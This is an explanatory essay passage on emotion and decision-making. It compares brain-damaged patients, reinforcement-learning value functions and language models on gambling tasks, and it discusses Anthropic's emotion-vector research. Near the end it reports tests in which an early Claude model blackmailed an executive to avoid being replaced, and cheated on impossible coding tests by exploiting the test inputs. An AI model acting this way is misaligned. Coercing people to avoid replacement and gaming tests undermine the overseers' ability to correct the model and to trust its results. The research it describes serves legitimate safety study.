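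The argument depends on emotions being hard to fake, and Collins doubts that they are hard enough to fake, because many psychopathic people seem trustworthy. Frank allows for some fakers, because he expects a population to end up with both honest people and cheats. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check, and cheats would do well. If nearly everyone cheated, the few honest people would take the trouble to find one another and would profit from trading together.

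In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) object that the game theory behind Frank's account relies on "constrained maximization", the much-criticised idea that it can be rational to hold back from cheating people who would hold back themselves. The problem is that once Rosa has paid, a Sam who cares only about money still does better by cheating. The example above avoids this because guilt changes what Sam wants, so paying her serves his own interests. But Rosa then has to be able to tell that his guilt is real.

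Other things besides emotion can make a promise believable. *Why do people keep their promises?* (Del Corral, 2015) also discusses reputation, which gives people a selfish reason to keep their word. A simple program can be more reliable than either. If Rosa and Sam both pay into an escrow program that neither can alter, it will divide the money as agreed, even though it feels no guilt.

A language-model agent is harder to trust than an escrow program. It can write that it would feel terrible about breaking a promise, but it loses nothing by saying so, and its operator can give it new instructions the next day. To make a believable promise, it would need a disposition that its operator can't easily change, and the other party would need some assurance of this, such as an independent audit or a contract that makes the operator pay for a breach.

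### Value functions and prediction errors

Marking options as good or bad before their outcome is known is the job that computers do most readily. A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. In reinforcement learning, a program can improve this estimate at every step by calculating a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- V(s) is the reward the program expected from the situation it was in, called s.
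- r is the reward it received on this step.
- V(s′) is the reward it now expects from the new situation, s′.
- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward that comes three steps later counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of its full size.
- δ (delta) is the prediction error. It is positive if things have turned out better than expected and negative if they have turned out worse.

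Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the idea with the loss of a chess piece in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Suppose a program estimates its probability of winning at 0.6, then loses a bishop and estimates 0.3 from the new position. The only reward comes at the end of the game, so r is 0. If γ is 1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The program then corrects its estimate for the earlier position by a fraction of this error. If the fraction is a tenth, that estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.57 before the game has ended.

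### Playing the card game with arithmetic

The Iowa Gambling Task needs only a simplified version of this formula, because each card's winnings and penalty arrive together. The learner can keep one estimate, V, for each deck and update it after every card:

new V = V + 0.1 × (r − V)

The 0.1 is the learning rate, the share of each error that the learner corrects. If V starts at 0, the first $100 from deck B raises it to 0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10, and the second raises it to 10 + 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 19. The net results come from the payment schedule that Chiu and Lin published.

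| Card | Result from deck B | Estimate for deck B | Result from deck D | Estimate for deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$100 | 10.0 | +$50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | +$100 | 19.0 | +$50 | 9.5 |
| 8 | +$100 | 57.0 | +$50 | 28.5 |
| 9 | −$1,150 | −63.7 | +$50 | 30.6 |
| 10 | +$100 | −47.4 | −$200 | 7.6 |

For the first eight cards, the learner prefers deck B, as many people do. After ten cards from each deck, it prefers deck D, the good one, with an estimate of 8 for D and −47 for B. The learner has no body, doesn't sweat, and can't explain why deck B is bad. Its low estimate marks deck B as bad, which is the job Damasio gave to somatic markers.

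The card game is much easier than the decisions that EVR got wrong. It has four options, the learner can try each one repeatedly, and the result comes at once as a sum of money. Someone choosing a spouse can't try each candidate repeatedly and average the results. To judge a new business partner, a learner has to work out which earlier people the new one resembles, and a list of four numbers, one for each option, doesn't help with that.

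### What if losses count for less?

The same learner plays like the patients if it counts every penalty at a quarter of its real size. The $1,250 penalty in deck B then counts as $312.50, so the ninth card scores −$212.50 instead of −$1,150.

| Estimate after ten cards | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties count in full | −32 | −47 | +14 | +8 |
| Penalties count at a quarter | +41 | +37 | +28 | +26 |

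The learner now prefers both bad decks. In the long run this happens whenever penalties count for less than half their actual size. If w is the weight the learner gives to penalties, ten cards from a bad deck are worth 1,000 − 1,250w and ten from a good deck are worth 500 − 250w. The two are equal when w is 0.5.

However, this doesn't fit the patients' other results. A learner that discounted penalties would have done well in the reversed game, where the patients did badly. It would still have preferred the bad decks in the long run in the reordered game, where the patients did as well as healthy people.

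A learner that forgets too quickly matches some of these results better. With a learning rate of 0.9, its estimate for deck B falls from about 100 to −1,025 after the penalty but returns to 89 after two more winning cards. The patients likewise avoided a deck after a large loss but soon went back to it. Such a learner would also do badly in the reversed game because it would forget the occasional large rewards. In the reordered game, its score would depend on how often it retried a deck that had recently lost money.

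Giving losses too little weight and forgetting them are different faults, but they can produce the same choices in the original game. Lowering γ, which might seem the natural way to model "myopia for the future", would change nothing here, because each penalty arrives at the same time as its card.

### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever told Patel about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has "hardcoded", and that people may need this to act effectively.

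Sutskever did not name the man, but the story resembles EVR's, although EVR's damage came from surgery to remove a tumour, not from a stroke or an accident. Sutskever's description of the slowness is fair, since Eslinger and Damasio reported that EVR could spend hours choosing a restaurant. But "extremely bad at making any decisions at all" goes too far, because EVR gave sensible answers to social problems and had a perfect score on a card-sorting test. The claim that the man felt no emotion also goes beyond the evidence, since patients with this kind of damage are often irritable and reject unfair offers more than other people do.

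One patient isn't enough to establish what emotion does in general. EVR may have lost a brain area that compares values without producing emotion. If so, a broken value function would still be a good analogy for his damage, but we would learn little about emotion from it. S.M., who lost most of her fear, had different problems from EVR, and the patients in the investment game made more money than healthy people. If emotion were a single value function, losing part of it should not help in one task and hurt in another, unless its estimates were already badly wrong for some tasks.

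Sutskever thinks emotions can be wrong. He gives the example of hunger, which guides people badly now that food is plentiful. He thinks emotions are still useful in modern life because they are simple, and simple signals work tolerably well in a wide range of situations. He was also tentative about whether machines lack anything. When Patel asked whether a model could pick up something like a value function from its training text, he replied that it could, but that this was not certain.

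The analogy has a further weakness. In the interview, Sutskever said that value functions were not then prominent in training language models. Developers typically graded only the finished answer and used that grade to adjust every step that led to it. A value function would let the model learn sooner that an approach was failing, but he thought developers could achieve the same things without one, only more slowly. If so, a model trained without a value function should need more training, but it should not make ruinous decisions afterwards.

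The human case seems different, because EVR lost his judgement as an experienced adult. His brain must have been using the damaged area to make choices, not only to learn from them. Similarly, a chess program that uses its value function to compare possible moves would play terribly without it. But when developers use a value function only to train a language model, they can remove it afterwards without affecting the model's answers. Such a model has no part that corresponds to what EVR lost, although it may have learned to compare options in some other way.

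In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a machine with a built-in measure of its immediate discomfort, called intrinsic cost, and a trained "critic" that predicts its future discomfort. He compared the built-in measure to pain and hunger, and the critic's predictions to emotions such as fear and elation. He concluded that such machines would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions.

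A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so LeCun's critic is a kind of value function. Whether its predictions count as emotions depends on what an emotion requires. If predicting a bad outcome were enough, the card-game learner would be afraid of deck B, which few people would accept. LeCun's machine would also use its predictions to plan its actions.

### Mood as a sign that things are improving

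Emotions pass quickly, but moods can last for days and affect decisions that have nothing to do with what caused them. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that this carryover is often useful, because mood reflects whether life has recently been going better or worse than expected.

In one set of experiments, people chose between sure amounts of money and gambles, and rated their happiness every few rounds. Their ratings depended less on how much they had won overall than on whether recent results had beaten their expectations. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants had the same result. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum matched these differences between results and expectations. This region receives signals from neurons that release the chemical dopamine.

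Eldar and colleagues represent mood as a running average of prediction errors, m, and add it to each new reward:

new m = m + η × ((r − V) − m)

new V = V + η × (f × m + r − V)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate and f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. Suppose a monkey expects ten pieces of fruit from every tree in a valley but finds 14 in each. If η is 0.1 and f is 1, m rises to 0.4 after the first tree, 0.76 after the second and 1.08 after the third. At the fourth tree, the monkey raises its estimate by 0.51 instead of 0.40. It learns faster because a run of good surprises suggests that the whole valley is improving, perhaps because spring has arrived.

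The same mechanism can mislead. In another experiment, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among participants with less stable emotions, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set, while those who had lost preferred the first. The wheel had nothing to do with the machines, so the emotion was incidental. An engineer could easily add a number like m to an AI system, but the system might then make the same mistake and lose some of the steadiness that people expect from a machine.

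Learning too little from bad surprises can also cause low mood. Suppose someone repeatedly bets $1 on a fair coin and adjusts their estimate of the average result after each toss. They move it 20 per cent of the way towards a result that is better than expected, but only 10 per cent of the way towards one that is worse. Their estimate will hover around a gain of 33 cents per toss, but the true average is zero, so results will fall short of their expectations by an average of 33 cents. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why depression and risk-taking sometimes occur together. They also think that mood can reinforce itself. A good mood makes results seem better, which improves the mood further until expectations exceed actual results and disappointment follows. This cycle may contribute to bipolar disorder.

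### What does a value function leave out?

A value function produces an estimate, but an emotion also changes what a person notices and how fast they act. A low estimate of a hiker's prospects would not by itself fix her attention on a bear or get her ready to run. It also wouldn't determine what she should do, because fear and anger both occur when prospects are bad but prepare people for different actions.

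An engineer could add some of these effects. A sudden fall in an agent's estimate could trigger the kind of interrupt Simon described, make the agent recheck its last few steps, or give it more computing time for the next step. The combination would be closer to an emotion than the estimate alone, but someone would have to design or train each connection, whereas in people one emotion produces many of these changes together.

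A value function also doesn't determine what is worth having. The card-game learner avoided deck B because its reward, r, was an amount of money, and Chiu and Lin found that people may score the game differently. They gave 48 students a version in which decks B and D won nine times out of ten, while A and C won five times out of ten. Decks C and D still made money in the long run, while A and B lost it. Over two games of 100 cards each, the students preferred B and D, the decks that won most often, and showed no significant preference for the profitable decks, C and D.

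The same learning rule can produce this preference if r is +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, whatever the amount. The long-run estimates are then 0.8 for B and D and 0 for A and C. The rule works equally well with either kind of reward, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. In the laboratory, the experimenter makes that choice by scoring the task in dollars. For an AI system, the developers make it, and they could define the reward by money, human approval or even a simulated bodily need.

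## How do language models do on the gambling tests, with and without added emotion?

A language model can play the card game without the updating rule that someone had to write for the arithmetic learner. A researcher describes the game in words, lists the results so far and asks for the next choice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way: GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They compared the models with 360 young people at two Chinese universities, 120 for each of three tests.

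All five models beat the people at an 80-round version of the Iowa Gambling Task. In the last ten rounds, people took 62 per cent of their cards from the good decks. GPT-4o took 71 per cent, and the other four models took more than 95 per cent.

The models also did well on a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four of them beat the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. Those four models' mistakes more often came from using the old rule after it had changed, while people made more random errors. However, the gambling card game is more informative, because EVR failed it but got a perfect score on the sorting test. A model could therefore pass the sorting test and still have a problem like his.

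### Why did the models choose better?

Li and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices of people and models to see how they differed. The formula gives each deck a score. After every round all four scores shrink, and the deck that the player has just chosen also gains or loses points:

new score = A × old score + value of the result

The value of a gain of size x is x^α, and the value of a loss of size x is −λ × x^α.

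- A is the share of the old score that carries over to the next round. Li and colleagues call it the learning rate, but it is closer to a measure of memory.
- α (alpha) is how much the size of a result matters. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large counts ten times as much. If α is close to 0, large and small losses count nearly the same.
- λ is the extra weight on losses, as in loss aversion.

A fourth number, consistency, measures how reliably the player takes the deck with the highest score.

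The table gives the average values. The last column shows how many $100 wins one loss would cancel, given those values, in deck B of the original game, which has nine wins of $100 for each net loss of $1,150.

| | Cards from good decks, last ten rounds | A | α | λ | Wins that the loss cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 7.3 |
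| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 14.6 |

A player who gives a loss the same weight as 2.4 wins will like deck B, because it has nine wins for each loss. The four most successful models all give a loss more weight than nine wins, so they would learn to avoid the deck. This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues changed the payments and the human averages hide large differences between people. But it fits the finding that healthy people often favour deck B.

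The values of A suggest that past results also affected the models' choices for much longer than they affected people's. For the average person, a result keeps only about 3 per cent of its influence after ten rounds, compared with 80 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The models may have seemed to remember more only because, before each choice, they received a written list of every earlier choice and its result. People saw the score for each round and a running total, so the comparison is unfair to them.

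The list also changes what the game tests, because a model with the full record can add up each deck's results, which human players can't easily do.

### Could the models have remembered the game?

Psychologists have been writing about the Iowa Gambling Task since 1994, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. A model that has memorized that decks C and D are the good ones can score well without learning anything from the cards. To limit this, Li and colleagues turned the decks into treasure chests, changed the payments and rotated the order of the options. They also tested GPT-4o on 19 variants of the game, including some about investments or medical treatments, and it kept the same preference between the good decks.

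These changes make it unlikely that the models were repeating a memorised answer, but they could still have recognised the kind of game. The new instructions kept the four options, the loan of 2,000 and the advice that some options are worse than others. A model trained on descriptions of the original game could avoid the chests with the largest rewards from the start, while human players usually learn to avoid them only by losing.

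### What does a good score show?

The models' success shows that a system can play this game well without a body. But it doesn't show that good judgement can develop without bodies playing any part, because language models learn from text by people, who have bodies and have written a great deal about greed, regret and bad investments. The arithmetic learner, which wasn't trained on text, is better evidence on that point, at least for this game.

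It is harder to draw conclusions about decisions outside the game. Researchers have some reason to connect the game with everyday life in people, because many patients who fail it also make ruinous decisions, but they have no such evidence for language models. A model may do well at the game because it is good at reading a list of numbers, a skill that doesn't help much with decisions such as choosing a business partner.

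### Betting when the odds are known

The third test was the Cambridge Gambling Task, which shows players the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour of the box with the coin and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of their points. The better guess is right 60 per cent of the time when the colours are split six to four, and 90 per cent of the time when they are split nine to one.

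The models almost always guessed the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the two colours were close in number. But people adjusted their bets to the odds more than the models did, betting about 25 per cent of their points when the odds were weakest and much more when the odds were good. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90 per cent whatever the odds, and Claude always bet more than 60 per cent. Gemini usually bet less than 30 per cent, but clearly more when the odds were best. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 earned more total points than people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini earned fewer.

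Li and colleagues describe the failure to adjust bets as a sign of cognitive dysfunction, common in people with addiction or depression. They also acknowledge that always betting 95 per cent gives the highest expected score. So whether the models that bet boldly played badly depends on the goal.

Suppose a player starts with 100 points and plays eight rounds with a 60 per cent chance of winning each one. Betting 95 per cent of the player's points each time multiplies them by 1.95 after a win and by 0.05 after a loss. Each round therefore multiplies the average by 0.6 × 1.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.19, which brings it to about 402 points after eight rounds. A few very lucky players account for most of that average. The most likely outcome is five wins and three losses, which leaves less than one point. A player who bets 20 per cent each time has a lower average, 137 points, but finishes with 127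 in the most likely case.

The 20 per cent comes from the Kelly rule, which gives the bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays as much as it risks, the rule is:

share to bet = 2 × probability of winning − 1

This gives a bet of 20 per cent when the chance of winning is 60 per cent, and 80 per cent when it is 90 per cent. People's bets were closer to this pattern than the bold models' were. The task rewards boldness because it resets everyone to 100 points after eight rounds. A player who loses nearly everything soon gets another chance, which someone investing their savings usually doesn't get.

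### How newer models handle risk

Later studies suggest that language models do not generally have a fixed attitude to the odds. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models playing poker entered fewer hands and raised less often as the cost of entering each hand rose, though some adjusted much more than others. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with 100 people on several tasks. Most models that were more cautious or bolder than the others on one task remained so on the rest.

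Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles. They wrote new gambles that resembled the classic ones, so that models would be less likely to recall them. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Models meant mainly for conversation, such as GPT-4.1, were less consistent, and their choices depended on which gamble came first and on whether the wording described gains or losses. The wording affected these models more than it affected people.

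This is a problem for the simplest version of the steadiness claim, because the conversational models were less steady than people in these respects even though they had no bodies and no quarrels from earlier in the day. Ge and colleagues also compared pairs of related models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning explained most of the difference. If they are right, the steadier models were steady because of what they had learned, not because they had no bodies, since the unsteady models had none either.

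Reasoning and conversational models both moved further from the highest expected payoff when they had to infer the odds from a list of past results. The change was small for most reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Good performance with stated odds therefore does not reliably predict how a model will do when it has to work the odds out, which is the usual situation in life.

Betting on future events avoids the problem of recall because nobody knows the results in advance. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models bet on football matches. The size of Grok's bets closely tracked its confidence, while Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, so its balance swung more than the others'. Claude cited the market's odds in every forecast but bet against them 58 per cent of the time, and it was the only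 model to lose money overall. Luck strongly affects profits over a single tournament, so how the models sized their bets is more informative than how much they made.

*KellyBench* (2026) tested models on a long series of bets and found that their bets often didn't follow their reasoning. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, but many then bet round numbers or the same amount each time. GPT-5.4 wrote about the rule at length but used a simpler one. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for calculating its bets but never managed to run it, and eventually it accidentally bet 98 per cent of its remaining money on one football match.

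Kimi failed because it repeatedly formatted its commands wrongly, though its failure looks like that of the patients who could say which decks were bad and still chose them. A fear of losing everything might have made Kimi check the bet, but so would a line of code that rejects any bet above a set limit.

### Models that chase their losses

Gamblers often bet more after losing to try to win the money back. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues looked for this habit in six small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30 per cent of the time. A $10 bet therefore returned $9 on average, so the best decision was to stop immediately.

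When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most about 3 per cent of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate rose to between 5 and 72 per cent, depending on the model. With these variable bets, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58 per cent on average after a loss. With fixed bets it rose by 10 per cent, only because they had less money left.

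Larger bets only partly explain the bankruptcies. In a further experiment, Llama went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it had to choose one bet of up to $70 and keep to it, but in 85 per cent when it could choose a new bet each round, with the same limit. It usually stopped at its first loss with a fixed bet, but played for about 16 rounds when it could change the bet.

Asking models to set their own goals also made them take more risks. In an investment game where every gamble lost money on average, it raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. The models often raised their targets during play, so the goals did not serve as stopping points. In the slot-machine game, telling models to maximise expected value reduced the harm from free betting.

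Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and don't claim that the models crave anything. Distress or craving may still explain why human gamblers chase losses, but the models' behaviour shows that a system can do much the same without bodily needs.

The models might have learned the habit from human text about gambling. Lee and colleagues think imitation explains little, because showing the models an example of a player who kept raising the bet increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. That is good evidence against copying from an example in the instructions, but a habit already learned in training would not need an example.

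In two of the models, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that partly predicted how aggressively the model would bet, but adding more of this pattern did not change the bets. They then calculated the difference in activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones, and adding that difference did raise the bets. Sweating in the Iowa task raised the same question of whether a signal causes the choices it accompanies, but in a language model researchers can at least test this by changing the signal.

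### Playing the card game after an angry story

If emotion left over from something else can distort human decisions, it might also affect a model that has just read about someone's anger. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Iowa Gambling Task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They asked each model to write a scene of about 100 words that would produce an emotion without naming it. One model wrote about a friend who lost a job to someone undeserving. The researchers then presented the scene as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling, and gave it the gambling task in the same conversation.

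The main experiment used four small models whose developers make them available to download: GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each played as three kinds of agent:

- The Query agent saw a list of all earlier choices and results.
- The ReAct agent wrote a short piece of reasoning before each choice.
- The Reflexion agent kept a short memory of lessons from the game and updated it as it played.

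Each combination of model and agent played 18 times in a neutral condition and 18 times after an angry scene. Ho and colleagues focused on the first 40 rounds, where they expected emotion to have the most influence.

Even without the angry scene, several combinations chose the good decks no more often than the bad ones. Any memory of the game from training did not help these models much, even though the payments were the familiar $100 and $50. The high scores of Li's larger models are not typical of language models in general.

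Anger had no consistent effect. Ho and colleagues compared angry and neutral play on four measures for each of the 12 combinations, which gave 48 comparisons. Two were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but we would expect two or three by chance. Both came from Qwen3 playing as a ReAct agent, which after the angry scene did worse in the first 20 rounds and made less money.

The experiment could have missed modest effects. For the Reflexion agents, it could reliably detect an effect of anger only if anger changed at least three or four choices, roughly, in a block of 20. For some of the other agents, it could detect a change of only one or two.

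Ho and colleagues found larger effects in particular situations. After a bad first 20 rounds, GPT-oss-20b with the Reflexion design was less likely to switch to the good decks when angry than when neutral, which they interpret as less sensitivity to penalties. Qwen2.5 as a Query agent settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry, a large difference that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. GPT-oss-20b with the same design settled later when angry. Because anger had opposite effects in different models, it would be risky to predict its effect on another one.

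People classified the emotions in the written scenes correctly about 95 per cent of the time, so the scenes expressed what the researchers intended. But a model can write an angry paragraph and then treat the card game as an unrelated task, so this doesn't establish that the models were in an angry state while they played. The results are therefore some evidence that models carry over less incidental emotion than people, but they don't show what would happen if the emotion were stronger or lasted throughout the game.

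### Adding a stored emotion

An experimenter can also add an emotional pattern directly to a model's internal activity, using vectors (lists of numbers) like those Anthropic has studied in Claude. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a model with only about one billion adjustable values. He recorded patterns of emotion-related activity while the model processed accounts of good and bad experiences. He later added part of a pattern back as the model made a choice, to imitate a somatic marker.

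The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where others had arrived safely. In some conditions it received a written account of what had happened to the travellers. The table shows how often it chose the red path, with 40 responses in each condition.

| | No stored emotion | Stored emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| No written account | 20% | 22% |
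| Written account | 52% | 80% |

Glover compares the model with only the written account to a patient with vmPFC damage, and the model with both the account and added emotion to a healthy person. He concludes that emotion turns knowledge into action.

The result is interesting but weak. The task is a single choice between two paths, so the model doesn't have to learn from wins and losses as it would in the card game. The model also strongly prefers blue, which explains why it chose the red path only 20 per cent of the time without help. The written account raised this to 52 per cent, which is about chance. Adding the vector then changed about 11 of 40 choices.

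Glover tried a range of vector strengths on the same task and used one that worked, which tends to exaggerate an effect. At that strength, about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories, and the percentages count only the valid ones. He also doesn't report adding a random vector of the same size for comparison. The emotion vector did nothing without the written account, so disturbing the model is not enough to make it choose the red path. But a random disturbance might have weakened its preference for blue and allowed the written account to have more influence. Lee and colleagues did make this kind of comparison when they changed their models' bets.

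In a second test, the model continued stories set in places that varied in how closely they resembled a dangerous one, and another AI model rated how threatening the continuations were. The stored emotion alone helped the model distinguish dangerous places from safe ones. The written account alone helped more, and adding the emotion to it brought no further improvement.

The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its comparison with patients is an assumption that the experiment didn't test. EVR had lost a function his brain once performed, while Gemma without the vector was working normally. It failed to act on the written account because of its preference for blue. A more forceful written warning might have overcome that preference as effectively as the vector did, but Glover did not try one.

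## Do language models have states that work like emotions, and do these help or harm?

Glover's experiment added an emotion to a model from outside. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotional patterns that a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already has. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* describes patterns for 171 emotions and gives evidence that some of them change what the model does. The researchers call this "functional emotions".

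### How the researchers found the patterns

Sofroniew and colleagues produced a vector for each emotion in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this came to 1,200 stories per emotion, or 205,200 altogether.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. They skipped the beginning of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
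4. They averaged the activity over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
5. They removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text, because the vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers. If it averaged (5, 2) in stories about fear and (3, 3) over all emotions, the "afraid" vector would be the difference, (2, −1). To measure how active this vector is in new text, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. Activity of (6, 1) scores 6 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 11, while (3, 3) scores 3. To steer the model towards fear, we add some of the vector to its activity. For example, adding half of it changes (3, 3) to (4, 2.5), and the model continues from there.

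### Do the vectors respond to what a message means?

Vectors that come from emotional stories might respond only to emotional words. To check this, the researchers gave the model messages from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

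In another version, the user felt "really great" and wanted help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user had taken 8,000 milligrams than 1,000, although the user sounded equally cheerful. The difference appeared only in later stages of processing, after the model had combined the number with the words around it. Knowledge about the dose therefore activates a pattern that represents fear, much as knowledge sets off a bodily reaction in Damasio's account, but without a body.

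The researchers also separated the user's emotions from those in the model's reply. They wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, such as one from a user who is sure that weeks of chest pain are nothing to worry about. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with their activity just before the reply (0.11). The activity just before the reply also predicted emotion in the reply better (0.87) than the activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

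### Changing what the model prefers

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every possible pair of 64 activities. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings scored 583. The "blissful" vector was generally more active for activities the model preferred, and the "hostile" vector for those it didn't.

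The researchers then added one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities, leaving the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had liked two activities equally, it would choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15 per cent of the time after a loss of 303.

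Across 35 emotions, the vectors that were most active for preferred activities also tended to raise preferences most when the researchers added them (a correlation of 0.85). So the vectors influence the model's preferences and don't merely accompany them. The added bliss was unrelated to the activities, so it worked like an incidental emotion. But the model only stated which activity it would prefer and never had to do any of them.

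### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test with more serious choices. The model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

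An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The "desperate" vector became especially active as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate to 72 per cent, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0.

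The 72 per cent figure shows what the pattern can do when researchers strengthen it, not how often it causes blackmail in normal use. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail. The fall to 0 is more informative about the unsteered model, because it suggests that the original 22 per cent depended on something that calm can suppress.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic compares this to losing one's hesitation. It is also a little like the case of S.M., whose lack of fear let her reach for dangerous animals.

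The researchers found similar effects in programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, it used a shortcut that relied on a special property of the test lists, so it passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating on a set of such tasks, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

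A person reading the model's reasoning would not always notice the desperation. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors for early signs of trouble.

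### Are these emotions?

The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's emotions and may go back to representing the assistant's afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that would amount to a mood, and they do not claim that Claude feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors affect Claude's behaviour but doubt that this makes them emotions. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation, for example as a threat, and reorganises how a person deals with it. A frightened person's attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, and the urge to escape grows. These changes last for a while and fade as the danger passes.

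Goldenberg and Gross find some support for the first function, since the vectors respond to what a situation means. But they object that each emotion has one consistent pattern in Claude, while in people the same emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions. This objection is weak because averaging 1,200 stories gives a single pattern however much the stories differ, so the method can't show that fear looks the same in Claude every time. They also think that emotions could exist in any physical form, including a group of people who react together to a threat. If so, it is unclear why a machine's emotions should vary as human brain activity does.

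Their objection about the second function is more serious. They argue that Claude processes every word through the same fixed structure, and that the vectors influence its output only as any other feature of the text would. In their view, nothing narrows Claude's attention, speeds up its decisions or changes its motivation.

But a person's brain also keeps the same structure during a fright, and only its activity changes. Something similar could happen in a language model. At each step, the model gives every earlier word a weight that determines how much that word influences the next one. Engineers call this calculation attention, and the weights depend on the model's internal activity. Adding a fear vector could therefore give more weight to words about a threat without changing the network's structure. Experiments could test whether it does, but the results that Goldenberg and Gross discuss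 cover only what the model said and chose.

### What would meet their standard?

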